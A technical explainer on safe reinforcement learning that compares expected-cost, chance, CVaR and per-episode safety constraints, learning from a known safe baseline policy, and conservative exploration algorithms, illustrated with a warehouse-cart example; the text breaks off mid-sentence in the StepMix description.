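# Safe reinforcement learning from a known safe policy: expected-cost constraints and per-episode safety

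## Constrained decision problems and the known safe policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, gets better at a task by trying actions and observing what follows. Because some actions can do damage, safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, which may apply to the finished agent, to the agent while it is still learning, or to both. One line of work gives the agent a baseline policy, a way of acting that already meets the safety requirement when learning begins, though it may earn little reward. The agent must then find a better policy without violating the requirement while it learns.

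### Reward, cost and the budget

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a car's position and speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task and lasts at most H steps. The agent learns over K episodes. It chooses a policy before each episode, follows it during the episode, and uses what it observed to choose the next policy.

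Every step yields a reward, which measures success, and a cost, which measures harm or the use of something scarce. Most of the theory scales both to lie between 0 and 1. The realised cost of an episode is the sum of the costs that occurred in it. The expected cost of a policy π, written V_c(π), is the average of that sum over all the episodes the policy could produce, and V_r(π) is the expected reward in the same sense. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines the two with a budget B:

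$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le B.$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the field's standard formulation and traces it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Some papers let episodes run forever and discount later costs instead of stopping at H steps, which changes the formulas but not the idea.

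The budget applies to an average. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) requires safety "in every episode", meaning that the expected total must satisfy the constraint each time. Other readings limit the worst cases or the cost of each single episode.

As a toy example, a warehouse cart makes one decision per trip, so H = 1. The cost is damage, and the budget is B = 0.40.

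| Action | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Drive fast | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Driving fast on every trip exceeds the budget, but the cart can choose at random before each trip, driving fast with probability 0.6. Its expected cost is then 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.40, exactly the budget, and its expected reward is 0.46, the most that any policy within the budget can earn. So the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues connect this with problems that have several constraints, but the cart example shows that it can happen with only one.

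### Why the first episode is the hard one

Suppose the cart's controller has never made a trip and has no information about any action except that its cost lies between 0 and 1. It must still act on the first trip, and whatever action it chooses has a cost of 1 in some warehouse consistent with that information. No algorithm can avoid this, because it has no data to learn from yet.

In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) studied repeated decisions with unknown rewards and costs. They showed that, in general, any algorithm that stays under the cost threshold at every round with high probability keeps losing reward at a constant rate relative to the best safe strategy. They also showed that a learner can avoid this constant rate of loss if it knows one strategy whose cost is strictly below the threshold.

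Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the existence of a safe policy does not make learning any safer if the learner does not know which policy is safe. A weaker guarantee is still possible in that case. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm whose total constraint violation stays below a fixed bound however many episodes it runs, although it does violate the constraint early on.

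Now suppose that driving the cart slowly is known to have an expected cost of 0.10, while the expected cost of driving fast is still unknown. This baseline lets the learner drive fast with probability 1/3 on the very first trip, because the expected cost is at most 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 0.40 even if fast driving has the maximum cost of 1. Li and colleagues begin their algorithm with the same calculation, using a policy that picks actions at random in place of fast driving. However, the bound applies to the average over the random choice between slow and fast driving, and a trip on which the cart drives fast still has an expected cost of 0.60.

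### Where baselines come from

For driving, Li and colleagues suggest a conservative rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. People can read such a controller and argue about it, but they usually won't know its expected cost as a number, and its rules are written for the situations its designers thought of.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) point to the "do-nothing" policy, which they regard as commonly available in applications. An agent that bids in advertising auctions cannot overspend if it never bids, so the cost of this policy is almost certain. But inaction can be harmful in other settings, such as driving on a motorway, and a policy that does nothing generates little data about the actions worth learning.

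Baselines can also be learned beforehand, from recorded data or a simulator. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do both in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. With recorded data, they fit a model of the environment and train a policy on it, with a penalty for leaving the region that the data cover. The weakness of this method is that the data contain little about states that were rarely visited during collection. With a simulator, they start from its model of the dynamics and assume a bound on the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between that model and the real dynamics. The baseline must then meet the budget under every model within that bound. If the true gap is larger than the bound, the argument for the baseline's safety no longer applies.

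### What "known" covers

Papers that assume a known safe policy often assume more than the phrase suggests, and it pays to take the assumptions apart.

At a minimum, methods require that the learner has the safe policy and can run it, and that the policy's expected cost is below B. Many also require the value of that expected cost. Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm takes both the policy and its expected cost as inputs, as does the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues. Requiring the value is harmless for a do-nothing policy, but it is a real demand for a rule-based controller because someone has to measure the expected cost.

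Li and colleagues show how the learner can do the measuring itself. It runs the baseline over and over and averages the realised costs. It stops at the first episode t at which the average lies below the budget by at least three times the width

$$w_t = H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{2t}},$$

where δ is the chance of failure that the user will tolerate. (This is their rule for a single constraint.) With K = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and an average that comes out at exactly 0.10, the cart needs 680 slow trips before it may try anything else. Had the baseline's cost been 0.25, closer to the budget, it would have needed about 2,700. Liu and colleagues describe the same procedure in an appendix and then treat the average plus one width as if it were the true cost. They prove that this cautious figure leaves at least half of the distance to the budget intact. The width they print shrinks as H grows, which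 looks too small for a total that can be anything from 0 to H, so Li and colleagues' version is the safer one to use.

A baseline whose expected cost is below B when it runs from the start of an episode may still incur a high cost if it takes over partway through, from a state that the learner's policy has reached. A careful driver who takes the wheel of a car already going too fast into a bend may be unable to avoid a crash. Wendl and colleagues hand control to the baseline in the middle of an episode, so they need to assume that, from every state, the baseline's expected further cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint. This is a strong assumption for a hand-written controller, and average cost measured from the usual starting point cannot confirm it.

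### Margins and regret

The baseline margin, m = B − V_c(baseline), is the budget minus the baseline's expected cost. For the slow cart it is 0.30. The largest margin, M, is the maximum over all policies, which here is 0.40, achieved by standing still. M therefore doesn't depend on the baseline, and m can never exceed it. The literature uses the name "Slater" for both, after a condition in optimisation theory that requires some strictly feasible solution. Stradi and colleagues define their Slater parameter as M, while Li and colleagues use "Slater margin" for the known policy's margin, m.

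The margin determines how much a learner may try. If an untested policy could cost as much as H, the learner can give it a probability of at most

$$\frac{m}{H - B + m}$$

and must run the baseline otherwise. With m = 0 this is zero, which is why the theory asks for a policy *strictly* inside the budget. A bigger margin is not simply better, however. If the cart used standing still as its baseline, it could drive fast on 40% of its first trips instead of 33%, but it would earn nothing on the rest.

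M matters even when the learner may violate the constraint during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the number of episodes that suffice to find a policy within ε of the best. With S states and A actions, the bound is of order SAH³/ε² if the final policy may exceed the budget slightly, and SAH⁵/(ε²M²) if it may not exceed it at all. The strict requirement multiplies the bound by H²/M², which is a factor of 100 in a ten-step task where the most cautious policy stays 1 below the budget.

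Regret measures what learning costs in reward. If π* is the best policy that meets the constraint and π_k is the policy run in episode k, then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) \bigr).$$

A cart that drives slowly for all 10,000 trips earns 0.06 less per trip than the best policy's 0.46, for a regret of 600. Its regret grows in proportion to K because it never learns. The usual aim is regret that grows like √K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Because regret is measured against the best *permitted* policy, a cart that always drives fast, earning 0.50 per trip, lowers its regret on each trip while breaking the budget. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by adding up only the positive terms. The problem does not arise for a learner whose every policy meets the constraint,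 since none of its terms can be negative.

Stradi and colleagues proved that for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than √K, regret must depend to some extent on the largest margin, with higher regret when that margin is small.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

A learner has only averages from a limited number of tries, and it needs to know how far to trust them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that an average of bounded observations strays far from the true mean. It yields a confidence bound: the average plus or minus a width that shrinks as the number of tries N grows. For one reward and one cost, Li and colleagues use

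$$\text{reward width} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(8SAHK/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \text{cost width} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4SAHK/\delta)}{2N}},$$

both capped at 1.

In the cart example, with one state, three actions, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, suppose the cart has made 2,500 slow trips with an average reward of 0.40 and 100 fast trips, which through slight bad luck averaged 0.39. A learner that relied on these averages alone would stop driving fast. The optimistic estimate adds the width to the average, which gives 0.51 for slow and 0.94 for fast. The estimate for fast is higher mainly because the cart has made so few fast trips. Optimism is meant to steer the learner towards actions it hasn't yet tried enough to rule out.

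For cost, the learner adds the width too, but now the sum is the pessimistic figure. With an average cost of 0.60 over the 100 fast trips, the pessimistic estimate is 0.87. The cart may drive fast only as often as it could afford to if 0.87 were the truth. Subtracting the width would have given 0.33, comfortably under the budget, and a cart that believed it would have driven fast on every trip at a true expected cost of 0.60. As fast trips accumulate, and if their average stays at 0.60, the permitted share rises towards the ideal 60% from below:

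| Fast trips so far | Pessimistic cost of driving fast | Permitted share of fast trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 39% |
| 400 | 0.74 | 47% |
| 2,500 | 0.65 | 54% |

In tasks with many steps, the learner must also estimate where its actions lead, and an error about the next state affects every later cost. Liu and colleagues account for this by multiplying the cost width by 1 + HS, which is enough for a proof but very cautious. In a problem with ten states, four actions, ten steps and the same K and δ, their formula adds at least 4.8 to the estimated cost of every step, although no step can cost more than 1. Implemented exactly as written, the algorithm would still be running the baseline at the end of the 10,000 episodes.

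## What "safe" can mean: averages, expectations, tails and single episodes

A policy can meet its budget on average and still exceed it badly in some episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but each of those ten episodes costs four times the budget.

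Whether this policy counts as safe depends on the definition. Write C_k for the realised cost of episode k, whose expected value is V_c(π_k). The main definitions, roughly from weak to strong, are these:

| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Summed violation | $\sum_k \bigl(V_c(\pi_k) - B\bigr)$ stays small |
| Violation without cancellation | $\sum_k \max\{0,\, V_c(\pi_k) - B\}$ stays small |
| Episode-wise expected-cost constraint | $V_c(\pi_k) \le B$ for every k |
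| Chance constraint (a realised-cost constraint with a stated probability) | $\Pr(C_k > B) \le p$ for every k |
| CVaR constraint | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k) \le B$ for every k |
| Realised-cost constraint, always | $\Pr(C_k \le B) = 1$ for every k |
| Step limit | the cost of each single step is at most b |

Here p is a tolerated probability, and CVaR_α is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Most of the definitions form a chain:

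$$C_k \le B \text{ always} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_k) \le B \;\Rightarrow\; V_c(\pi_k) \le B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no summed violation.}$$

The CVaR constraint also implies the chance constraint with p = α. But a policy can meet the chance constraint and fail the expected-cost constraint, or the reverse. The same is true of the step limit and the realised-cost constraint, unless their thresholds are such that meeting one guarantees meeting the other.

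### Violation summed over training

The weakest definition adds up V_c(π_k) − B over all the episodes. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this "cumulative" or "soft" violation. An episode whose policy stays below the budget contributes a negative number, which offsets an excess elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse cart, with its budget of 0.40, alternates between fast trips (expected cost 0.60) and slow ones (0.10). Over 10,000 trips, the fast ones add 5,000 × 0.20 = 1,000 to the sum and the slow ones subtract 5,000 × 0.30 = 1,500. The total is −500, so the cart has no violation by this measure, although it ran a policy over the budget on every second trip.

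The term "error cancellations" for this effect comes from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). The effect matters in practice because many popular algorithms penalize cost, raising the penalty while the policy is over budget and lowering it when the policy is under. Müller and colleagues point out that such algorithms oscillate around the best policy, and that the average of their policies settles but the individual policies may not. They add that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for driving into a wall in the episode before.

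Counting only the positive terms removes the cancellation, so the alternating cart's total is 1,000. A bound on this sum implies a bound on the plain sum, but not the other way round. It also limits how many episodes can go far over budget. If the total is at most 1,000, at most 2,000 episodes can have an expected cost that exceeds the budget by 0.5 or more, though those could be any of the episodes.

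The known bounds can also be too large to be informative. Yu and colleagues list a bound of order H²√(S²AK) for the algorithms in the 2020 paper. With ten states, four actions, ten steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, this is 200,000 before any constants or logarithms, while the largest possible violation, ten units in every episode, is 100,000. The bound falls below the largest possible violation only after about 40,000 episodes.

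### The constraint behind "zero violation"

If the sum of the positive parts is zero, then V_c(π_k) ≤ B in every episode, which is the episode-wise expected-cost constraint. Theory papers that start from a known safe policy nearly always mean this constraint, though their wording suggests a stronger guarantee. Yu and colleagues guarantee "no constraint violation in every episode", but their formula requires only that each policy's expected cost stay within the budget. Liu and colleagues define "zero constraint violation" the same way.

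In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the difference between safety on average and safety in every episode. Their abstract describes an algorithm that maintains safety throughout learning, but an appendix explains that the constraint is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where d is the budget. In their test with a remote-controlled race car, the cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions with an obstacle, so a policy could hit the obstacle occasionally and still meet a positive budget.

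The meaning of "hard" varies between papers. Yu and colleagues use it for the sum of positive parts, which still concerns expected costs, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) uses it for limits that apply at each step of each episode. The meaning of "episode-wise" also varies. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) applies "episode-wise expected violation" to a sum over episodes in which negative terms remain, which is the weakest definition in the list.

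| Phrase | Used by | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| "zero constraint violation" | Liu and colleagues | Expected cost of the policy in every episode |
| "episode-wise safety" | Kitamura and colleagues | Expected cost of the policy in every episode |
| "hard constraint violation" | Yu and colleagues | Excess expected cost, summed without cancellation |
| "instantaneous hard constraints" | *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* | Cost of every step |
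| "episode-wise expected violation" | *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* | Excess expected cost, summed with cancellation |

The expected-cost constraint sometimes adds very little to the weaker sums. For example, a cart that follows a rota and drives fast on exactly six trips in every ten breaks the constraint on 6,000 trips out of 10,000. A cart that instead decides at random before each trip, driving fast with probability 0.6, never breaks it, because each of its policies has an expected cost of exactly 0.40. Yet both carts make about 6,000 fast trips and do about the same damage. The constraint does rule out a long stretch of bad policies that the learner compensates for later, such as a month of nothing but fast driving.

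An expected-cost constraint does not distinguish between policies with the same mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming note that the usual penalty methods depend only on the difference between mean cost and budget, so they treat a policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every episode the same as one that incurs a cost of 100 in every tenth episode and none in the others.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" refers to

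These guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ, or 1 minus some multiple of δ. The probability concerns the learner's estimates, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 95% of episodes are safe.

The learner's confidence bounds fail if the data are unrepresentative. In the proof by Yu and colleagues, the true dynamics lie inside the learner's confidence set in all K episodes with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The averages for reward and cost lie within their stated widths, also with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The safety argument relies on a correction for errors in the dynamics, which is large enough with probability at least 1 − 14δ. To guarantee that the correction is large enough with 95% probability, δ must be about 0.0036.

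Vignola and colleagues' guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the chance that their model's error bars are wrong, and the other the chance that none of the sampled models is close enough to the real dynamics. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explicitly conditions its whole analysis on a "success event", in which the estimates are good.

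None of this concerns the luck of a single episode. Suppose that a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and the budget is 0.01. Suppose also that a theorem guarantees the expected-cost constraint with probability 95%. Then, in at least 95 out of 100 repetitions of the entire learning process, every policy has at most a 1% chance of crashing. If a learner uses that allowance in full for 1,000 independent episodes, the chance that it never crashes is

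$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

A crash is all but certain, and the expected number is ten. The guarantee has held throughout.

A smaller δ would not help much. It widens the confidence bounds, so the learner is more cautious at first, but once it has enough data it may use the full 1% budget again. To keep the chance of *any* crash in 1,000 episodes below 1%, the budget would have to fall to about 0.00001. In the 5% of repetitions where the estimates fail, the theorem gives no guarantee, so the learner might run policies over the budget in every episode.

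### From the mean to the tail

An expected-cost constraint does say something about bad episodes, provided that costs are never negative. By Markov's inequality, for any number j ≥ 1,

$$\Pr(C_k \ge jB) \le \frac{V_c(\pi_k)}{jB} \le \frac{1}{j}.$$

This is because if more than one episode in j cost at least jB, those episodes alone would push the average above B. With a budget of 25, a policy may incur a cost of 100 in one episode out of four, or 250 in one out of ten, if its other episodes cost nothing. The tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use last up to 1,000 steps, and in some of them each step above a speed limit costs 1. A policy could exceed the limit at every step of one full-length episode in forty, stay below it in the rest, and meet the budget exactly.

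The inequality gives almost no protection against exceeding the budget itself. With a budget of 25, a policy whose cost is 26 in 25 of every 26 episodes and 0 in the other has an expected cost of 25. It meets the constraint but exceeds the budget in about 96% of episodes.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore limits the probability of exceeding the budget directly. This rules out the policy with ten costly episodes in a hundred when p is below 10%. But a chance constraint ignores the size of the excess. With p = 5% and a budget of 25, a policy that costs 1,000 in 4% of episodes and 0 in the rest satisfies the constraint, though its expected cost is 40. So neither constraint implies the other at the same budget B. Tightening the expected-cost budget to pB does guarantee the chance constraint, but it also excludes many policies that seldom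 exceed B. For p = 5% and B = 25, the expected cost would have to stay below 1.25.

Much of the theory uses expectations because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the two can be added, estimated and optimised with the same tools. Chance constraints are harder to work with. The set of policies that satisfy one is generally not convex, as the chance-constraint paper notes, which makes it harder to search, and small errors in the learner's model can cause large errors in the predicted probability of exceeding the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the model predicts that a policy will cost exactly 25 in every episode, so that it never exceeds the budget. If the true cost is 25.1, the policy exceeds the budget every time, although its expected cost is only 0.1 higher than predicted.

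CVaR takes both the frequency and the size of bad episodes into account. Tetteh and Fleming define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F_C⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes does not exceed. For their example with α = 0.1 it is 100, the average of the ten worst episodes in a hundred, and the policy fails. The choice of α matters a great deal, however. With α = 0.5, the ten episodes at 100 share the tail with forty at 0. The CVaR drops to 20 and the same policy passes. At α = 1, CVaR is just the mean.

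A CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst episodes can't be lower than the average cost of all episodes. It also implies the chance constraint with p = α, because if a fraction α of episodes all exceeded B, their average would too. It still allows a single very bad episode. If one episode in a hundred has a cost of 250 and the others have a cost of zero, the worst ten average 25, which just meets the budget.

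*SteinGate* (2026) generalizes these choices by applying a smooth function h to the total cost of an episode before taking the average. Different choices of h reflect different attitudes to risk. If h leaves the cost unchanged, the average is the ordinary expected cost. If h stays near 0 up to the budget and rises steeply to 1 beyond it, the average approximates the probability of exceeding the budget.

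### Every episode and every step

The strictest form of the realised-cost constraint requires C_k ≤ B with probability 1, which implies the expected-cost, chance and CVaR constraints. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues argue for similarly strict requirements in planetary exploration, where one violation could end the mission (*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

The realised-cost constraint can sharply reduce reward when outcomes are random. Suppose the slow cart's expected cost of 0.10 comes from one trip in ten that does damage worth 1, while the other nine do none. With B = 0.40, the constraint then forbids slow driving. It also forbids fast driving, which does damage worth 1 in six trips out of ten. The cart can only stand still, for a reward of 0 instead of 0.46.

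A safety requirement can also limit the cost of every step. If each of H steps may cost at most b, the episode costs at most Hb, so the step limit implies the realised-cost constraint whenever Hb ≤ B. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, b can be at most 0.025, while a limit of 0.5 per step would allow a total of 500. A limit of 25 on the total still allows a single step to incur the maximum cost of 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that meeting a cumulative budget in expectation does not make each executed action safe either.

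A step limit that changes during the episode can match the realised-cost constraint exactly. Let the limit be whatever remains of the budget:

$$b_1 = B, \qquad b_{h+1} = b_h - c_h,$$

where c_h is the cost of step h. Because costs are non-negative, the total stays within B if and only if each step costs no more than what remains. This conversion is central to the fullest comparison of the definitions, by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

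The survey covers seven formulations. Four use expectations or probabilities: the expected total cost, the expected number of visits to unsafe states, the probability of visiting any unsafe state, and the expected cost at each step. The other three must hold with probability 1 and limit the total cost, the cost of each step by a fixed number, or the cost of each step by a varying number. The survey proves that the varying step limit covers the other two in its family, thanks to the remaining budget. (CVaR and violation summed over training are not among the seven.)

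It makes a parallel claim for expectations, that a limit on the expected total cost can be turned into limits on the expected cost of each step. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the step limits in the proof are the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy being evaluated. No step limits fixed in advance are equivalent to the limit on the total. For example, with two steps and a budget of 1, a policy might be free to choose a cost of 0 or 1 at each step. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on only the first step is acceptable, and so is one that does so on only the second. Step limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 each, so they also allow a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on both steps, for a total of 2.

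The remaining-budget rule also has a practical weakness. It determines which actions fit within the budget now, but not whether any action will fit later. Wachi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a limit of 0.1 in a state where every action has a cost of 0.5. No action there satisfies the limit, so the agent has to avoid reaching that state.

The survey also records when each algorithm is safe. It lists 18 algorithms that learn from live interaction under a limit on expected total cost, but lists only DOPE as guaranteed safe during training. For the rest, any guarantee applies only after learning has converged. The same is true of the two algorithms it lists for a total-cost limit that must always hold. How strictly a method defines safety is therefore a separate matter from whether its guarantee covers training.

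### When the expectation is enough

If the budget is zero and costs can't be negative, meeting the expected-cost constraint guarantees, with probability one, that the realised cost is zero at every step of every episode. This is because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero.

Both conditions matter. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a threshold of zero but gives safe states a slightly negative cost. With T + 1 time points and a tolerated failure probability q, an unsafe state costs 1 − q/(T + 1) and a safe one costs −q/(T + 1). The deductions of q/(T + 1) add up to q over an episode, so a total expected cost of at most zero means that the expected number of unsafe states is at most q, which still allows unsafe episodes.

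A true zero budget also removes the slack that learning from a baseline depends on. No policy can have a negative cost, so the baseline margin m can't be positive, and the learner may never try anything whose cost isn't already known.

An expected-cost constraint is more useful when the cost records failure. If an episode costs 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure, and a constraint with B = 0.01 is a chance constraint that allows failure in 1% of episodes. All the theory of expected cost then applies to the probability of failure, which people care about.

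Many tasks count unsafe steps instead. If N is the number of unsafe states that the agent visits in an episode, then

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N],$$

since an episode with at least one unsafe visit contributes at least 1 to the average. The survey uses this inequality to show that a limit on the expected count is a cautious substitute for a limit on the probability of failure. How cautious depends on how long the agent stays in trouble. A car that leaves the road in 1% of episodes, and then spends 50 steps off it, has an expected count of 0.5, so a limit of 0.01 would reject it. Ending the episode at the first unsafe state makes N at most 1, and the two quantities agree.

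Discounting, which gives later steps less weight, can invalidate the argument. In a 1,000-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a failure at the last step has a weight of only 0.00004. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that the resulting violation of the failure limit shrinks in proportion to one minus the discount factor. It also gives a correction that restores the limit exactly but requires more caution. In this example, the corrected constraint is about 2,300 times as strict because the failure could come at the last step.

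Small failure budgets are also hard to certify. Suppose the learner must measure its baseline's crash rate with the stopping rule by Li and colleagues. With a budget of 0.01 and the cart's settings of K = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it would need about 610,000 episodes without a crash before it could try anything new, but the whole run has only 10,000 episodes.

### Which harms can be averaged

An average is the right thing to limit when episodes draw on a common pool, because low use in one episode can offset high use in another. Suppose the costs of 0 and 100 in the first example are litres of fuel. Over 1,000 independent episodes, the policy uses about 10,000 litres, with a standard deviation of about 950, against a total allowance of 25,000. The operator can be practically certain of staying within the allowance and has no reason to mind that some trips use more than others. Much the same is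 true of ordinary wear on tyres or bearings, and of spending from an annual budget.

The same fuel needs a realised-cost constraint if each vehicle has a 25-litre tank and can't refuel. One trip in ten then ends with an empty tank, and the fuel left over from the other nine can't help the stranded vehicle. Wear also needs a realised-cost constraint if too much of it breaks a part.

An insurer can average repair bills over thousands of cars, but later safe trips don't undo an injury to a pedestrian. Adding collisions with people to a general cost total is a poor choice, because the agent could then stay within budget by offsetting an occasional collision with many smooth trips. Requiring that no episode ever include a collision would usually rule out driving altogether. A separate cost that records only whether a collision occurred makes the tolerated risk explicit. Its budget still has to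 account for the number of episodes, since a small risk per trip will produce a steady number of collisions across a fleet.

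## Keeping reward close to the baseline's

A company that already runs an acceptable recommendation system may worry less about damage than about losing customers while a new system learns. Conservative exploration defines safety for such cases using reward alone, with no separate cost. Throughout learning, the agent must earn nearly as much reward as the baseline policy would have earned.

### Banking the surplus

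The idea comes from bandits, which are problems where each episode is a single decision (H = 1). *Conservative Bandits* (2016) interrupts the exploration of a standard bandit algorithm with phases that build up a budget. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended this to problems where the expected reward is a linear function of known features, such as those of a customer and an advertisement. Their condition applies to the running total. If π_b is the baseline and f is the fraction of its reward that the operator is willing to lose, the episodic form of the condition is

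$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_r(\pi_j) \ge (1-f)\,k\,V_r(\pi_b) \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and f is 10%. The required total rises by 9 per episode, so every baseline episode adds 1 to the learner's surplus. After nine of them, the learner can run an episode that earns nothing and still meet the requirement, because its total of 90 is 90% of the 100 that the baseline would have earned in ten episodes.

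An untested policy's expected reward is unknown, so the learner has to use a pessimistic estimate, the lower confidence bound. At first this bound is 0, and one try uses up what nine baseline episodes add to the bank. If later data raise the bound to 7, a try takes only 2 out of the bank, and a policy whose bound is above 9 adds to it.

In each round, Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, CLUCB, picks the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate and calculates the lowest running total of reward consistent with its data if it plays that action. It plays the action if that total meets the requirement, and the baseline otherwise. They bound its regret by that of the ordinary optimistic algorithm, which grows roughly like √K, plus a constant for the rounds spent on the baseline.

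The condition doesn't limit how much reward the learner can save up. After 900 baseline episodes, it may run the worthless policy 100 times in a row. A floor of 9 on each policy's expected reward forbids running the worthless policy by itself even once. But like the cart's budget, the floor allows a random mixture. Running the worthless policy with probability 10% and the baseline otherwise has an expected reward of 9.

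In practice CLUCB tends to stay on the baseline for too long. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, traced much of this to loose estimates. They simulated a version of the earlier bandit algorithm that could compute its running total exactly. Its regret was almost the same as that of an unconstrained learner, while the version that relied on confidence bounds had much higher regret. The requirement itself therefore added little regret, and most of the increase came from the learner's inability to prove that it was meeting the requirement. Their own algorithm counts the rewards it has received, minus an allowance for luck, and considers every action that passes the test instead of only the one with the highest optimistic estimate. They also studied a looser rule that checks the total only at fixed times, which lets the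 learner recover from bad choices between checks.

### From single decisions to episodes

In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) applied the running total to tasks with many steps. They considered comparing the rewards actually received with the baseline's, but rejected this because even the best policy can fall short through bad luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow like the square root of the number of steps, making the condition steadily looser. They therefore used expected rewards, as in the formula above, so the total reward actually received may be lower.

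For bandits, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* constrains the reward actually received. For example, if the baseline always earns 10, nine rounds of earning 10 leave enough room for one round that earns 0.

Building up a surplus of reward is harder if the task never restarts. Exploration can leave the system in a state from which even the baseline gets little reward, so returning to the baseline may not produce a surplus straight away. For such tasks, Garcelon and colleagues prove a bound on the time spent on the baseline that grows like the square root of the total time, whereas their bound grows only logarithmically when all episodes begin in the same state.

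They tested the version without restarts on a simulated stockroom that holds up to six items and has random demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative learner met its requirement at every tolerance they tried, while the unconstrained learner broke it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small. But this baseline already earned 94% of the maximum, so exploring could gain little.

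### StepMix and the floor under every policy

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the running total with a floor L that every policy's expected reward must reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, this constraint holds in all K episodes.

This is the episode-wise expected-cost constraint in another form. If each step's cost is 1 minus its reward and the budget is H − L, a policy meets the budget exactly when its expected reward is at least L. The baseline margin m is then V_r(π_b) − L, and the largest margin M is V_r(π*) − L.

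Their algorithm, StepMix, takes the rewards as known and learns the dynamics. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it computes an upper bound on the reward still to come after each action, and picks the action with the highest bound. The result is the optimistic policy. The bounds come from Bernstein's inequality, which, unlike Hoeffding's, takes variance into account. An action gets a tighter bound if the states it may lead to are about equally valuable.
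3. It builds H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
4. It computes a lower confidence bound, $\underline{V}_h$, on the expected reward of each candidate.
5. It looks for the smallest h whose lower bound is at least L. If that is 0, it runs the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, it runs the baseline, which it can do without knowing the baseline's expected reward. In all other cases it mixes candidate h with its neighbour h − 1, giving the neighbour the weight

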